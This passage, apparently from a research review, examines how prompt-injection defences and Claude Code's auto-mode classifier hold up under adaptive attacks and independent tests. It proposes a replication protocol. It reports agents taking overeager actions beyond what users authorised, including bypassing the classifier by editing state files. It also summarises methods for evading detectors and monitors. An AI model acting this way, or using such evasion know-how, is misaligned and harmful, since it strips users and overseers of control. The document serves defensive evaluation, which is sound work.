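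Other teams have reached similar conclusions with different methods. Jia and colleagues, as summarised by Narisetty and colleagues, optimised attacks with access to the model's internals. On two benchmarks, these succeeded between 80% and 100% of the time against StruQ, and 46% and 88% of the time against SecAlign. Pandya and colleagues broke both defences with an attack designed around the models' architecture. Zhan and colleagues' attacks on eight defences for agents and Bhagwatkar and colleagues' attack on PromptArmor support the same conclusion. A mistake in one team's copy of a defence is unlikely to explain this many separate failures.

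*The Attacker Moves Second* was co-written by Chawin Sitawarin, who helped to develop StruQ, one of the defences it reports breaking. This probably makes that result more credible. Five of its authors also developed CaMeL, which isn't one of the 12 defences it tested, and this probably limits its credibility as an independent test. The paper also didn't test Progent or any other system that enforces fixed rules on an agent's actions. Its attack success rates above 90% therefore can't be applied to such out-of-band enforcement, and the low rates for Progent and CaMeL come from much weaker attacks. Nobody has yet published an outside test that uses the same strong attack against both kinds of defence.

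An attacker can defeat a detector by getting it to overlook a text, but an attacker who faces a fixed policy must reach the goal through permitted actions or interfere with whatever writes the policy. That may well be harder, though it may be easy in an office assistant that needs broad permission to read files and send mail.

### How well informed should the test attacker be?

A practical objection to such tests is that they give the attacker unrealistic advantages. Someone who hides an instruction in an email may not know which defence the recipient's agent uses, may never see how the agent responds, and is unlikely to get 160 attempts on one task. Ji and colleagues rely mainly on fixed templates for much the same reason. On this view, a 95% success rate reflects laboratory conditions, and a company that rejected a defence because of it might end up with no protection.

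Nasr and colleagues reply that they want to know whether a defence works, not how much effort it takes to break. They follow the cryptographic principle that a system should remain secure when the attacker knows its design, which they trace to Auguste Kerckhoffs in 1883. They accept that a defence may legitimately depend on an attack requiring too much computation to carry out. But an attack that takes a day on a cluster of ordinary graphics processors requires far less computation than breaking a modern cipher.

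Their results for MELON show roughly how much an attacker gains from knowing the defence. MELON runs the agent once normally and once with a request to summarise the tool results in place of the user's request. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, MELON concludes that the call came from an injection. On Llama-3.3-70B, search succeeded 76% of the time with no information about the defence. With full knowledge of the paper and the code, it succeeded 95% of the time, because it could write injections that behaved differently in the second run. Secrecy would therefore have stopped about a fifth of the informed attacker's successful attacks.

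This answers the part of the objection about knowledge of the design, but not the part about feedback. The uninformed search still learned from its earlier attempts, the human contestants could watch the agent work, and the attacks on detectors used a confidence score that a stranger sending an email would not see. The narrower objection that these tests assume an attacker who can practise therefore remains.

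How easily an attacker can practise against a defence depends on the product. Anyone can download Protect AI's detector and PromptGuard, so an attacker can practise on a private copy without alerting anybody. A company's own unpublished policy for Progent is much harder to copy. Practice on one system also helps against another only if the attacks carry over. There is some evidence that they do, since Pandya and colleagues' attack succeeded up to 85–95% of the time on prompts that they had not used to develop it. If attacks carry over, one skilled person could supply them to many unskilled attackers.

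Some attacks succeed without inside knowledge of a defence or practice against it. Chang and colleagues' rewriting model was given no information about the defences or the results of its attacks, yet successful attacks rose from zero to seven in 40 against the undefended agent and from zero to eight in 40 against MELON. A defence that fails such a test is vulnerable to attackers of ordinary ability, so its developers can't excuse the failure by objecting that real attackers lack inside knowledge or practice.

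The objection is strongest as a warning about the high percentages, which show that a capable attacker can find a way through, but not how often the attacks that reach a real mailbox would succeed. Nasr and colleagues did not set out to measure how much time or money an attacker needs to beat each defence, which is what a company choosing between two imperfect products would most like to know. They agree that detectors can usefully block unsophisticated attacks. A company might reasonably install one on that basis, provided it doesn't give the agent access that would be safe only if the detector stopped every attack.

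### Developers' figures beside outside figures

The table gives attack success rates, except in the row for Data Sentinel. For most rows, the second team changed several things at once, so the gap between the two figures can't be attributed to any one of them.

| Defence | Developers' figure | Outside figure | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | 1.0% | 4.2%, or 2.6% with one adaptive attack | Smaller model as agent and policy writer; 160 AgentDojo cases |
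| CaMeL | No successful attacks of the kinds covered | 0.2% | Several cooperating agents; five models; no security policies; one author in common |
| CaMeL | No successful attacks of the kinds covered | 2.5% (1 of 40) | Rewritten cases; GPT-5.6-Luna |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 7.5% (3 of 40) | Rewritten cases; GPT-5.6-Luna |
| PromptArmor | 0% | 75.5% | Bhagwatkar and colleagues' adaptive attack on Slack tasks |
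| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 17.5% (7 of 40) | Rewritten cases |
| Meta SecAlign | 2% | 96% | Automated search on AgentDojo |
| StruQ | Near zero | 100% of cases tried | Attacking model trained by reinforcement learning |
| Data Sentinel | Missed almost no attacks | Missed every attack tried | Attacking model trained by reinforcement learning |

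## Tests commissioned by the vendor

The code for most of the defences in those re-runs is public. The maker of a commercial product usually keeps its code private, but it can pay an outside firm to test the product. How much such a test adds to the maker's own figures depends on how freely the firm could work.

Auto mode, a feature of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, is a useful case because several parties have tested it. Claude Code runs commands and edits files on a programmer's computer, and originally asked the user to approve these steps. In auto mode, a classifier built on a language model approves or blocks the agent's actions in the user's place.

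Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced auto mode on 24 March as a preview for one group of customers. Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. Auto mode became generally available on 10 July. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August, while Enterprise customers would still have to choose it. A later edition of the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), checked against version 2.1.322, lists auto mode as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

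### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two layers of protection. A probe scans web pages, files and other tool results before the agent reads them, and adds a warning to any text that looks like an attempt to hijack the agent. A classifier then judges the agent's actions before they take effect. It receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's explanations, so instructions injected into a web page can't reach it directly. The attacker has to mislead the agent into an action that the classifier will also rate as safe and in line with the user's request.

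The classifier does not check tools that only read or search, or edits to files inside the project folder, which the user can review through version control. It checks all other actions, including shell commands and web requests, in two stages. A fast first stage leans towards blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first has flagged. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and tries another approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user takes over.

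Like out-of-band enforcement, the classifier controls what the agent does. But its decisions come from a language model, so nobody can read a list of rules to find out what it will permit.

Anthropic first measured the system on three sets of actions. The system blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, which Anthropic reports as the false-positive rate. It missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders, and 17% of 52 "overeager" actions, in which an agent trying to help had gone beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic collected the 52 from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

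The 17% miss rate represents about nine misses, and because there were so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misclassified the action as one the user had agreed to. Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" and concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

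### The study of 1,053 testers

Few users seem to review that carefully. Anthropic reports that they approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so the approval rate alone can't show how many dangerous commands users approve. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor. The testers knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. During each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which did not run even if the tester approved it.

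The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6%, and auto mode blocked it in 937, or 89%. Only auto mode blocked the command in 800 cases, and only the tester did in six, so both caught it in 137 and both missed it in 110. If each tester had also reviewed everything that auto mode allowed, the number of commands blocked would have risen only from 937 to 943.

Testers also became less careful as the session went on. They refused about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat.

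The gap is far too large to be chance, but it may not be the same in other settings. The testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would not damage their own projects. They also knew they were being evaluated, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic does not say how many different dangerous commands it used or who wrote them. If a few commands appeared repeatedly, the 89% reflects auto mode's performance on those few. The article also does not give a false-positive rate for auto mode in these sessions.

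Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

A second comparison used real sessions from May and June that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged for review. A language model judged that 6.3% of the manually approved sessions contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. This is weaker evidence than the tester study because users chose their own mode, and those who chose auto mode may have been doing different work. The percentages also depend on which sessions the safety systems flagged. If they flagged more trivial incidents in auto mode, the share of serious ones would fall even if auto mode prevented no harmful actions.

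### The Trajectory Labs test

The tester study did not use prompt injections. Anthropic commissioned a separate test for those from Trajectory Labs, a start-up. In its job advertisement *AI Red Teamer*, the start-up says it works with leading AI companies and attacks their products to find weaknesses. It ran 72 scenarios ten times each. An attack counted as successful if it would have caused irreversible harm outside a test, such as a leak of sensitive data or financial fraud. No attack succeeded against Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode.

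Each of the three Claude models faced 720 attacks, although Anthropic's statement that none of the "720 attack attempts" succeeded could also be read as 720 in total. This follows from the results for OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, which Trajectory Labs also tested, using the model GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks succeeded 5.83% of the time in Auto-review, a mode similar to auto mode, and 19.03% of the time with full access, which is 42 and 137 successes out of 720. If the 720 attempts had been split evenly between three models, each would have faced 240, and no whole number of successes out of 240 gives 19.03%. The upper bounds of 0.42% for 720 independent attempts and about 4.1% for 72 scenarios therefore apply to each Claude model separately.

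The test provides very little evidence about auto mode itself, because the attacks almost never worked without it. With permission checks switched off, the average attack success rate against Anthropic's latest models was 0.09%. If this average covers the same three models, it amounts to two successes in 2,160 attempts, and the drop to none with auto mode could easily have happened by chance. The effect of an approval mode is much clearer for Codex, where Auto-review stopped about 70% of the attacks that succeeded with full access. Anthropic advises readers to treat the results as measuring the underlying model, because the test left out the safeguards in the companies' own browser extensions.

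Trajectory Labs optimised the attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, an older model, and then used them on all the other models. Anthropic describes them as unseen attacks for every model in the comparison, which helps make the comparison fair. Anthropic does not say whether Opus 4.7 was running in auto mode during the optimisation. If it wasn't, this was a static test of auto mode.

Results for the same model also differ between tests. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports an attack success rate of 0% for Opus 5 on 129 browser scenarios with auto mode on. In a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded 2.0% of the time after 15 attempts.

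Anthropic says the 72 scenarios were "held out from Anthropic", so its engineers could not have tuned auto mode to them. Trajectory Labs presumably wrote them, but the article does not name an author or say whether Anthropic specified the kinds of attack. It mentions no separate report and no release of scenarios or logs, and Trajectory Labs does not appear to have published its own account. Nobody outside the two companies can therefore recount the errors or group similar scenarios, as CASCADE's published records allowed outsiders to do.

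The comparison with Codex also needs some caution, because Anthropic paid for the test of a competitor's product. Trajectory Labs gave both products the same browser connection and ran GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest reasoning level, which suggests an effort to be fair. But OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review about a week before Anthropic published, and Anthropic acknowledges that this could change the results.

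### The pilot with Apollo Research

Anthropic also ran a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions to see which ones auto mode would miss. The attacks covered data theft, threats related to AI safety and a broad set of other failures, so the pilot tested more than prompt injection. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks with recommendations. Anthropic then improved the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about the environment it was protecting.

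Apollo then tested the new version on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of those that the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those that the old version had caught. Across both the shared and unseen attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

The pilot shows more about auto mode than the Trajectory Labs test does, because it started from attacks that got through. Developers sometimes fix the reported examples and leave the underlying weakness in place, and the unseen set helps guard against this. A fall of this size on new attacks suggests that at least some of the improvement was general. The result doesn't show how the new version would do against attacks Apollo designed after studying it. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use, since Apollo designed the attacks to find failures.

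Apollo published its own account of the pilot on 13 July, according to Apollo Research's *From Research to Product*, and ran a similar pilot on Auto-review with OpenAI in September. It also sells a competing product, which Apollo Research's *Announcing Watcher Live* advertises as a monitor that blocks dangerous actions in Claude Code and Codex. Apollo therefore has reason both to find faults in auto mode and to stay on good terms with Anthropic, whose agent its product monitors.

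### A stress test by outside researchers

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest published miss rate for auto mode and describes itself as the first independent evaluation of it. The paper examines requests in which the user's aim is clear but its limits are not, such as asking an agent to clean up old branches of a project without saying which ones.

According to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the team wrote 128 requests covering four kinds of maintenance work: cleaning up branches, cancelling jobs, restarting services and deleting stored files. Within each kind, they varied how specific the request was, how much an action could affect and how risky the environment was. Claude Code carried out the requests in auto mode with Sonnet 4.6, taking 253 actions that changed something. Claude Opus judged whether the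 user had authorised each action, and people verified its judgments.

| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Unauthorised actions | 27 | 115 |
| Authorised actions | 22 | 89 |

Auto mode missed 115 of 142 unauthorised actions (81.0%, 95% interval 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 19.8% of authorised ones.

Some of the misses came from the rule that edits inside the project folder skip the classifier. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file that recorded the state of the system. The published percentages imply that 51 of the 115 misses were such edits and that the classifier checked and allowed the other 64. The miss rate among the actions it checked was still 70.3%. Agents may make such edits less often in practice, because a programmer's computer is more likely to have the usual tools.

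Ji, Li and colleagues say that their 81.0% does not contradict Anthropic's 17%, because the tests used different material. They describe the 17% as a rate on production traffic, but it comes from the 52 overeager actions, which an employee had refused or someone had later flagged. This helps explain the difference, because each of those actions had already seemed wrong to someone. The stress test used borderline cases, in which an authorised target is often next to an unauthorised one. A collection that depends on people noticing problems will tend to omit such cases.

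The rate also depends on where the researchers drew the line between authorised and unauthorised actions. Reasonable users might disagree about some of the 142, and a more permissive judge would have counted fewer misses. But the high false-positive rate suggests that auto mode had trouble telling the two kinds of action apart, and was not simply more permissive than the researchers.

The stress test did not involve an attacker, so the 81.0% is not an attack success rate. It also does not describe the current product, since Anthropic has changed the classifier several times since April. Nobody appears to have repeated the test on a later version.

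### The result of 26 August

According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, the researcher Johann Rehberger reported on 26 August that attacks on Claude Code with Opus 5 in auto mode had succeeded in three or four of five runs per configuration. Rehberger called the samples small.

Small samples alone can't explain why Rehberger's attack succeeded in three of five runs when Trajectory Labs found a success rate of 0%. The 95% interval for Rehberger's result is about 15% to 95%, and even its lower end is well above 4.1%, the more cautious upper bound for the commissioned test. Both results can be true because they cover different kinds of attack. Rehberger's was not among the 72 scenarios, and Willison later agreed with a reader that it was not a classic prompt injection. Neither result is an estimate of how often attacks on ordinary users succeed.

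Anthropic closed Rehberger's report as "Informative" rather than treating it as a vulnerability to fix. According to Crosley, the company described auto mode as a convenience feature backed by a best-effort classifier, not a security guarantee. In its view, the real protection comes from using the operating system to isolate the agent and from controlling the agent's network connections.

This is more modest than some of Anthropic's earlier statements. Willison quotes Anthropic's Cat Wu as telling him in July that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". The August announcement was more careful, saying that auto mode does not eliminate risk and recommending that people still review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. Rehberger thought that the 0% figure and the response to his report sent mixed messages. Crosley considers the response honest but thinks Anthropic should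 never have marketed the figure as a property of the product. He has a good case, because the commissioned test mostly measured the models.

Anthropic released new versions of Claude Code on 1 and 2 September. They narrowed the range of actions that auto mode approves on its own and added a setting that blocks the agent from reading files outside its working folders. For unattended sessions, a new option automatically denies any action that would otherwise need a person's approval. Crosley points out that Anthropic does not claim in the release notes that these changes would have stopped Rehberger's attack.

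### Degrees of independence

The independence of an auto mode test depends more on who paid, who picked the cases, who had access to the system and who could publish than on whether an outside firm carried it out. These arrangements differ from test to test.

| Test of auto mode | Who started it | Who chose the cases | Who published the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid testers | Anthropic | Not stated | Anthropic |
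| Trajectory Labs | Anthropic | Not stated, but Anthropic had not seen them | Anthropic |
| Apollo pilot | Anthropic and Apollo | Apollo | Both |
| Stress test | The researchers | The researchers | The researchers |
| Report of 26 August | Rehberger | Rehberger | Rehberger |

A testing firm usually wants more work from the vendor that pays it, so it may hesitate to propose the test most likely to embarrass that vendor, even if it reports its results honestly. Vendors do have a good reason to pay, since few people would do as much of this work for free. Most of the testing that companies publish is even less independent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 states that the company ran most of the model's evaluations in-house.

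Unpaid testers have interests too. A researcher who breaks a well-known product gets more attention than one who fails to, and some researchers have a product of their own. *Shall We Approve?* (2026), for example, compares auto mode with CAPER, the approval system the paper proposes.

The choice of cases probably affected the results for auto mode more than payment did. Anthropic's 17% and the researchers' 81.0% came from different ideas of what a hard case looks like. Keeping the cases secret from the vendor stops it from tuning the product to them. But if the vendor specifies the kinds of attack, the testers may still leave out the kind that works, even if they write every scenario themselves.

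Access to a vendor's systems lets a tester do more, but it makes the test harder for others to repeat. Apollo could work with records of real coding sessions and have Anthropic change the classifier during the pilot, which an outsider could not do. Trajectory Labs tested publicly available versions of both products, so another firm could repeat its test if it had the scenarios and the old versions still ran.

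Anthropic has not released auto mode as a separate system, so *Ajar* (2026), which measures how much unnecessary access defences leave open, had to test it inside Claude Code. The researchers could score only the actions that Claude proposed, so auto mode was tested on fewer cases than the other defences. *Shall We Approve?* ran the official program but set the classifier's model to GPT-5.6-Luna. Its results therefore cover Anthropic's rules and instructions combined with another company's model, a combination that Anthropic's customers don't normally use.

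A vendor's control over publication can mislead readers even when every published figure is correct. If attacks succeed against a defence in 1% of scenarios, a test of 72 independent scenarios has a 48% chance of recording no successful attacks. If the vendor commissioned three such tests and published only the best result, the chance that it would show no successful attacks would be 86%. There is no sign that Anthropic did this, and it has published some unflattering figures, including the 17%. But readers can't rule out selective publication by any vendor that doesn't disclose how many tests it commissioned and whether the testers were free to publish.

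Apollo now says it will focus mainly on embedded evaluations, which it expects to give a more complete picture than attacking monitoring systems from outside. Embedded evaluators may see much more than Trajectory Labs could, but they will depend more on the company for access, so their right to publish will matter more.

The EU AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to carry out and document adversarial testing, but it does not require a second team to replicate the results for any particular defence. Audits of the kind envisaged in Illinois SB 315 and California AB 1405 might not include replication either, because an auditor can check that a developer followed its own procedures without running any attacks.

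## What a replication should check

An outside team testing a published defence will find little official guidance. NIST, the US standards institute, invited comments until 31 March 2026 on draft advice about benchmark tests. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* says that consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge". NAAIMES (2026), a best-practice document on the website of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, excludes adversarial testing and tests of agents, although many of its practices apply to agents too.

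The errors that researchers have found in earlier tests suggest that a team should reproduce the original figures before testing a defence on a new model. Otherwise, the team can't tell whether a bad result comes from the new model or from a mistake in its own set-up.

| Step | Question | Result that counts against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Claim | Which attacker, goal, agent and rate does the claim cover? | No test result could contradict it |
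| 2. Identity | Did the system in the description produce the figures? | Logs show that another component or setting made the decisions |
| 3. Reproduction | Does the developers' code give their figures on their cases? | The figures fall outside a tolerance set beforehand |
| 4. Single changes | Does the result hold with another model, other tasks, other attacks or another agent framework? | Attack success passes a set limit after one change |
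| 5. Costs | What do ordinary users lose in the same runs? | False positives exceed the claimed rate, or the agent completes far fewer tasks |
| 6. Adaptive test | Can an attacker who knows the defence beat it within a stated budget? | Attacks succeed on more cases than a set limit allows |
| 7. Records | Can other people recount the result? | The released decisions do not add up to the published figures |

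### Writing down the claim

The claim that a detector "stops prompt injection" is too vague to test. A testable version would be that an outsider who can write one email and does not know about the detector gets a GPT-4o agent protected by it to make a forbidden payment in 1% of AgentDojo's banking cases. Before running any tests, the replication team should send its wording to the detector's developers, who could otherwise object afterwards that the team tested something they never promised.

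If the paper is vague, the team can ask the developers for the details listed in a checklist by Chang and colleagues. The checklist covers what information the defence needs (such as which sources to trust), where it intervenes, which kinds of attack the developers tested and which they consider out of scope. A successful attack of a kind the developers openly excluded does not refute their claim, though their customers may still want to know about it.

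The claim also needs a definition of success. *Render Before Reading* (2026) uses a strict one, under which the agent must complete the attacker's goal with the right details, and a relaxed one that also counts incomplete attempts. The agent's standing instructions can affect the results too. With Claude Haiku 4.5 and the default instructions, no attack succeeded, but in the records the agent often put off financial actions when details were missing. The researchers therefore told it that it had enough information and should not ask for clarification. A second team that kept the default instructions might credit a defence for attacks that failed because the agent was cautious.

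### Identifying what ran

Before the first run, the team should record the code revision, the exact model version, all prompts and thresholds, and the version of the test set. In their audit of CASCADE, Abasıkeleş-Turgut and Gümüş used a single revision of the code and identified the test set by its hash, a short string that changes if anyone alters a single character of the data.

A replication should check which version of a benchmark the original study used. AgentDojo first had 629 attack cases. According to *SecOPD* (2026), the paper on the defence of that name, version 1.2.1 has 949. The office setting accounts for all of the growth, from 240 cases to 560. If attacks never succeeded in the office setting and succeeded 30% of the time elsewhere, the same agent and attacks would produce an average attack success rate of 19% on the first version and 12% on the later one. NIST also has a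 modified copy, *AgentDojo-Inspect*, which extends the original in four ways.

Such details are often missing or wrong. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security and found at least one of nine pitfalls in every paper. The pitfalls include unclear model versions and inputs cut short to fit the model's length limit. *SoK* (2025), a comparison of attacks and defences, treats results on models hosted by their makers as measurements made on a particular date. Its software logs the prompts, responses, settings, number of queries and time of every run.

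The log should also show what each component of the defence received and decided. The team can then switch off the component credited with the results. If the figures barely change, something else produced them, as happened with most of the denials by CASCADE's pipeline without Llama 3.

### Reproducing the original table

The team should start with the developers' own code, model and cases, and run them without the defence first to check that the attacks work.

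When a replication unexpectedly finds that no attacks succeed, it should check whether a fault in the test explains the result. This happened in the office setting during the Progent re-run. Narisetty and colleagues ruled out a fault by confirming that the injection had reached the model and that the model could achieve three of the six attacker goals when asked directly.

People should read a sample of the scored results, because automatic scoring can err in either direction. *The Attacker Moves Second* describes an attacking model that earned high scores against StruQ by repeating a phrase many times, which made the target likely to echo it but showed nothing about the defence. In *SecOPD*, the researchers read 46 answers to maths problems that the undefended model had solved and the defended model had apparently failed. Twelve were correct, but the scorer had misread them or rejected their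 format.

Small differences between runs are normal. Progent's average attack success rate was 4.2% over three identical runs, with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. Llama 3, the reviewer in CASCADE, gave inconsistent verdicts in 23 of 360 groups of identical texts, even at temperature zero. The team should therefore repeat the whole run before it draws conclusions from a small gap.

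A replication should report larger gaps between its results and the published ones. Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce the results for MELON, PromptArmor and CaMeL, so they printed the published figures and marked them as non-replicable. This was honest, but readers would have learned more if the team had printed its own figures alongside them.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once the team has reproduced the original result, it can find out what the result depends on by changing one thing at a time, running the test with and without the defence, and undoing each change before making the next.

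The Progent re-run changed both the agent's model and the policy writer's model. Testing all four combinations of the two models would have separated the effects of these changes. A second change can also go unnoticed. *SecOPD* allowed the model 32,768 tokens of context in runs with the new defence, but only 16,384 in runs with no defence or with Meta SecAlign. The difference may not have affected the results, but a reader can't be sure.

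Four changes are worth making:

- **The model.** *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the strongest fixed attack on each of several defences with the strongest adaptive one. The average attack success rate rose by 20.1 percentage points on Qwen3-4B and by 11.5 on Llama-3.1-8B. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* is a good pattern for a larger comparison, since it scored all 13 models in the same way on the same four settings.
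- **The tasks.** *PIArena* (2026), a platform that runs many defences on many benchmarks, found that defences that work on one benchmark often fail on others.
- **The attacks.** A second fixed set, written by other people, shows whether the defence merely recognises the wording of the first.
- **The agent framework.** This is the software that passes text between the model and its tools. *LoopTrap* (2026), a study of attacks that keep an agent from finishing its work, repeated its tests on two frameworks with the same models, tools, tasks, attacker settings and limit on steps. The same design would suit a test of a defence.

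A defence that holds up under each change separately could still fail when changes are combined, such as when a weak model works on long tasks. If money remains, the team can test the combination its readers are most likely to use. If attack success falls to zero after a change even without the defence, the team needs stronger attacks to test the defence.

### Measuring the cost in the same runs

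The team should measure benign utility and false positives with the same settings that produced the attack success rate. Otherwise a developer could report security at a strict threshold and usefulness at a lenient one.

Reporting only the success rate of fixed attacks can hide a defence's problems. In *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark that generates its own attacks, fixed attacks on the model DeepSeek-v4-Pro succeeded less than 10% of the time without a defence. The detector PIGuard reduced this to zero, but the agent then completed only 54.4% of ordinary tasks, down from 89.5%, and the generated attacks still succeeded 8.2% of the time.

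A replication should report delay and price separately. In tests by Bhagwatkar and colleagues on two AgentDojo settings, attack runs took about 8,400 seconds with CaMeL and 3,300 with their own defence. Their Sanitizer used about half as many input tokens as an undefended agent but 2.67 times as many output tokens. Companies usually charge more for output tokens, so a single token total would mislead a buyer.

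A replication should also check why tasks fail. The same team examined nine tasks on which the agent repeatedly did worse with the Sanitizer. It attributed two failures to text that the Sanitizer had removed and seven to mistakes by the agent. Because this team developed the defence, an outside team should make its own judgments.

### An adaptive test with a budget

The budget should state how many attempts the attacker gets on each case, what the attacker knows about the defence, what the attacker sees after each attempt, and how many hours people spend. The simplest stopping rule ends a case at the first confirmed success or when the attempts run out, whether or not the team expected that result.

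The number of attack rounds can decide a test's result. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) ran more than 20,000 attacks on nine configurations, using a program that revised its attacks over hundreds of rounds. In a separate comparison of three models with secrets in their instructions, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4 revealed every secret within ten rounds. Claude Sonnet 4.6 took longer but also revealed them all, so a test that stopped at ten rounds would have made it look safer than it was.

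The team should also run the same attack procedure without the defence. They should carry out some of the attacks by hand, as Nasr and colleagues recommend even to a defence's developers. Nasr and colleagues add that no experiment can prove a defence robust, so the best possible outcome is that a serious attempt to break it fails.

### Fixing the verdict in advance

A team that chooses its limits after seeing the data can call almost any result a success or a failure. Before the first run, the team should write the limits down, date the document and, ideally, publish it.

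A replication needs a measurable criterion for whether a defence works. Narisetty and colleagues write in their protocol that near-zero attack success under a strong adaptive attack would support out-of-band enforcement, but they give no number for "near-zero" and no test of "strong". It is therefore hard to tell whether their result, a 2.6% success rate for one hand-written attack, meets the criterion.

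The protocol should also name the statistical method. NIST's report on evaluation statistics, AI 800-3, favours generalised linear mixed models, which can allow for some test cases being harder than others. It illustrates them with results from 22 language models on three ordinary benchmarks and finds that the mixed models often measure uncertainty more precisely than current methods.

### An invented example

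Suppose a detector's developers report that it cuts attack success on AgentDojo from 30% (285 of 949 cases) to 1% (nine cases) and flags 2% of harmless tool results (20 of 1,000 texts). An outside team agrees on the following plan.

| Test | Trials | Needed to confirm the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Original cases without the detector | 949 cases, run three times | Attack success between 25% and 35% |
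| Original cases with the detector | 949 cases, run three times | On average, at most 18 successes per run |
| Harmless texts | 1,000 from the developers and 1,000 new ones | At most 27 false alarms in each set |
| New model, tasks, fixed attacks and framework, one at a time | 300 cases for each change, with and without the detector | At most 7 successes with the detector after each change |
| Ordinary tasks | 97 tasks, run three times with and without the detector | Benign utility falls by at most 5 percentage points |
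| Adaptive attack | 60 cases, up to 100 attempts on each | At most 6 cases hijacked |

The limit of 18 successful attacks is twice the developers' count. If the cases were independent, a detector with a true rate of 1% would exceed this limit less than 1% of the time, and one with a true rate of 3% would stay within it about 2% of the time. The limit after each change, seven successes in 300, is looser because the team has fewer cases for each change. Seven successes would put the upper end of the 95% interval at 4.7%. Even so, a detector with a true rate of 1% throughout would exceed this limit after at least one of the four changes about 5% of the time. The team might therefore decide in advance to repeat a test once, on new cases, if the detector narrowly exceeds the limit.

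For the adaptive test, the team draws 60 cases at random from those in which the fixed attack works without the detector. It also runs the adaptive search on 20 of them with the detector off, and discards the search as too weak if it hijacks the agent in fewer than 15. The whole plan needs at most 16,676 agent runs. At the price Debenedetti and colleagues gave for GPT-4o, these would cost about US$930, not counting the detector or the model that writes the attacks.

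The verdict is "confirmed" if every result is within its limit. It is "confirmed within narrower limits" if the results on the developers' own cases and the harmless texts are as expected but another test's result is outside its limit. For example, suppose the detector passes with a new model, new tasks and a new framework, but 27 of 300 attacks in the second fixed set succeed and the adaptive attack hijacks 33 of 60 cases. The team would report that the detector stops AgentDojo's standard attack at about the claimed rate but does not reliably stop reworded attacks or an attacker who can practise against it.

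The verdict is "not confirmed" if results on the developers' own cases or on harmless texts fall outside the limits. This does not always mean the claim is false. An average of 25 successes per run would exceed the limit, but the 95% interval would run from 1.8% to 3.9%, so the detector might be only slightly worse than advertised. The team should publish the interval with the verdict.

### When the result does not repeat

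Before publishing a failed replication, the team should send the defence's developers its code, settings and logs and give them a fixed period, perhaps a month, to look for mistakes. The developers know the system best and may quickly spot a missing prompt or a wrong threshold. If they find an error, the team should correct it and rerun the test.

The developers should not be able to delay publication indefinitely, or to change the defence and have the old result withdrawn. An improved version is a new system, and the team can report its result next to the first one. The team should publish what it ran and include any reply from the developers. "We measured 6% with this revision and this model" is fairer and easier to check than "the defence does not work".

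Successful replications need as much scrutiny as failed ones. A scoring error can make a bad defence look good, and nobody has much reason to check for errors when both teams are pleased with the result. If people search for errors only after failures, the published record will make defences look better than they are.

### Publishing the attacks

Other people can check a replication properly only if they can see its attacks, but criminals can use published attacks too. Nasr and colleagues accept that their methods could be misused, but argue that withholding them would be more dangerous because developers would go on deploying defences that only appear to work. This argument is persuasive for attacks on research prototypes that few people use, but weaker for a working attack on a popular product that the vendor has not had time to fix.

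Researchers have tried several compromises. *Beyond Instruction Override* (2026) publishes its attack data and code under a non-commercial licence, along with the defences whose licences allow redistribution. *Prompt Injection Mitigation with Agentic AI, Nested Learning, and AI Sustainability* (2026) prints sample attacks and explains how to generate more, but offers the full set of 301 only to academic researchers who ask for it. A security firm or a journalist would have to rebuild the set and could not be sure of having the same attacks.

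According to *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised*, by the security firm Gray Swan, anyone can have the scenarios, the scoring system and 95 attacks that worked on an open model but on no closed one. AI companies receive attacks on their own models, government institutes in Britain and the United States receive everything, and the firm keeps some attacks back for future tests. This limits the harm, but testing a defence for a closed model on the 95 public attacks alone would make the defence look better than it is, because those attacks are already known to fail against closed models.

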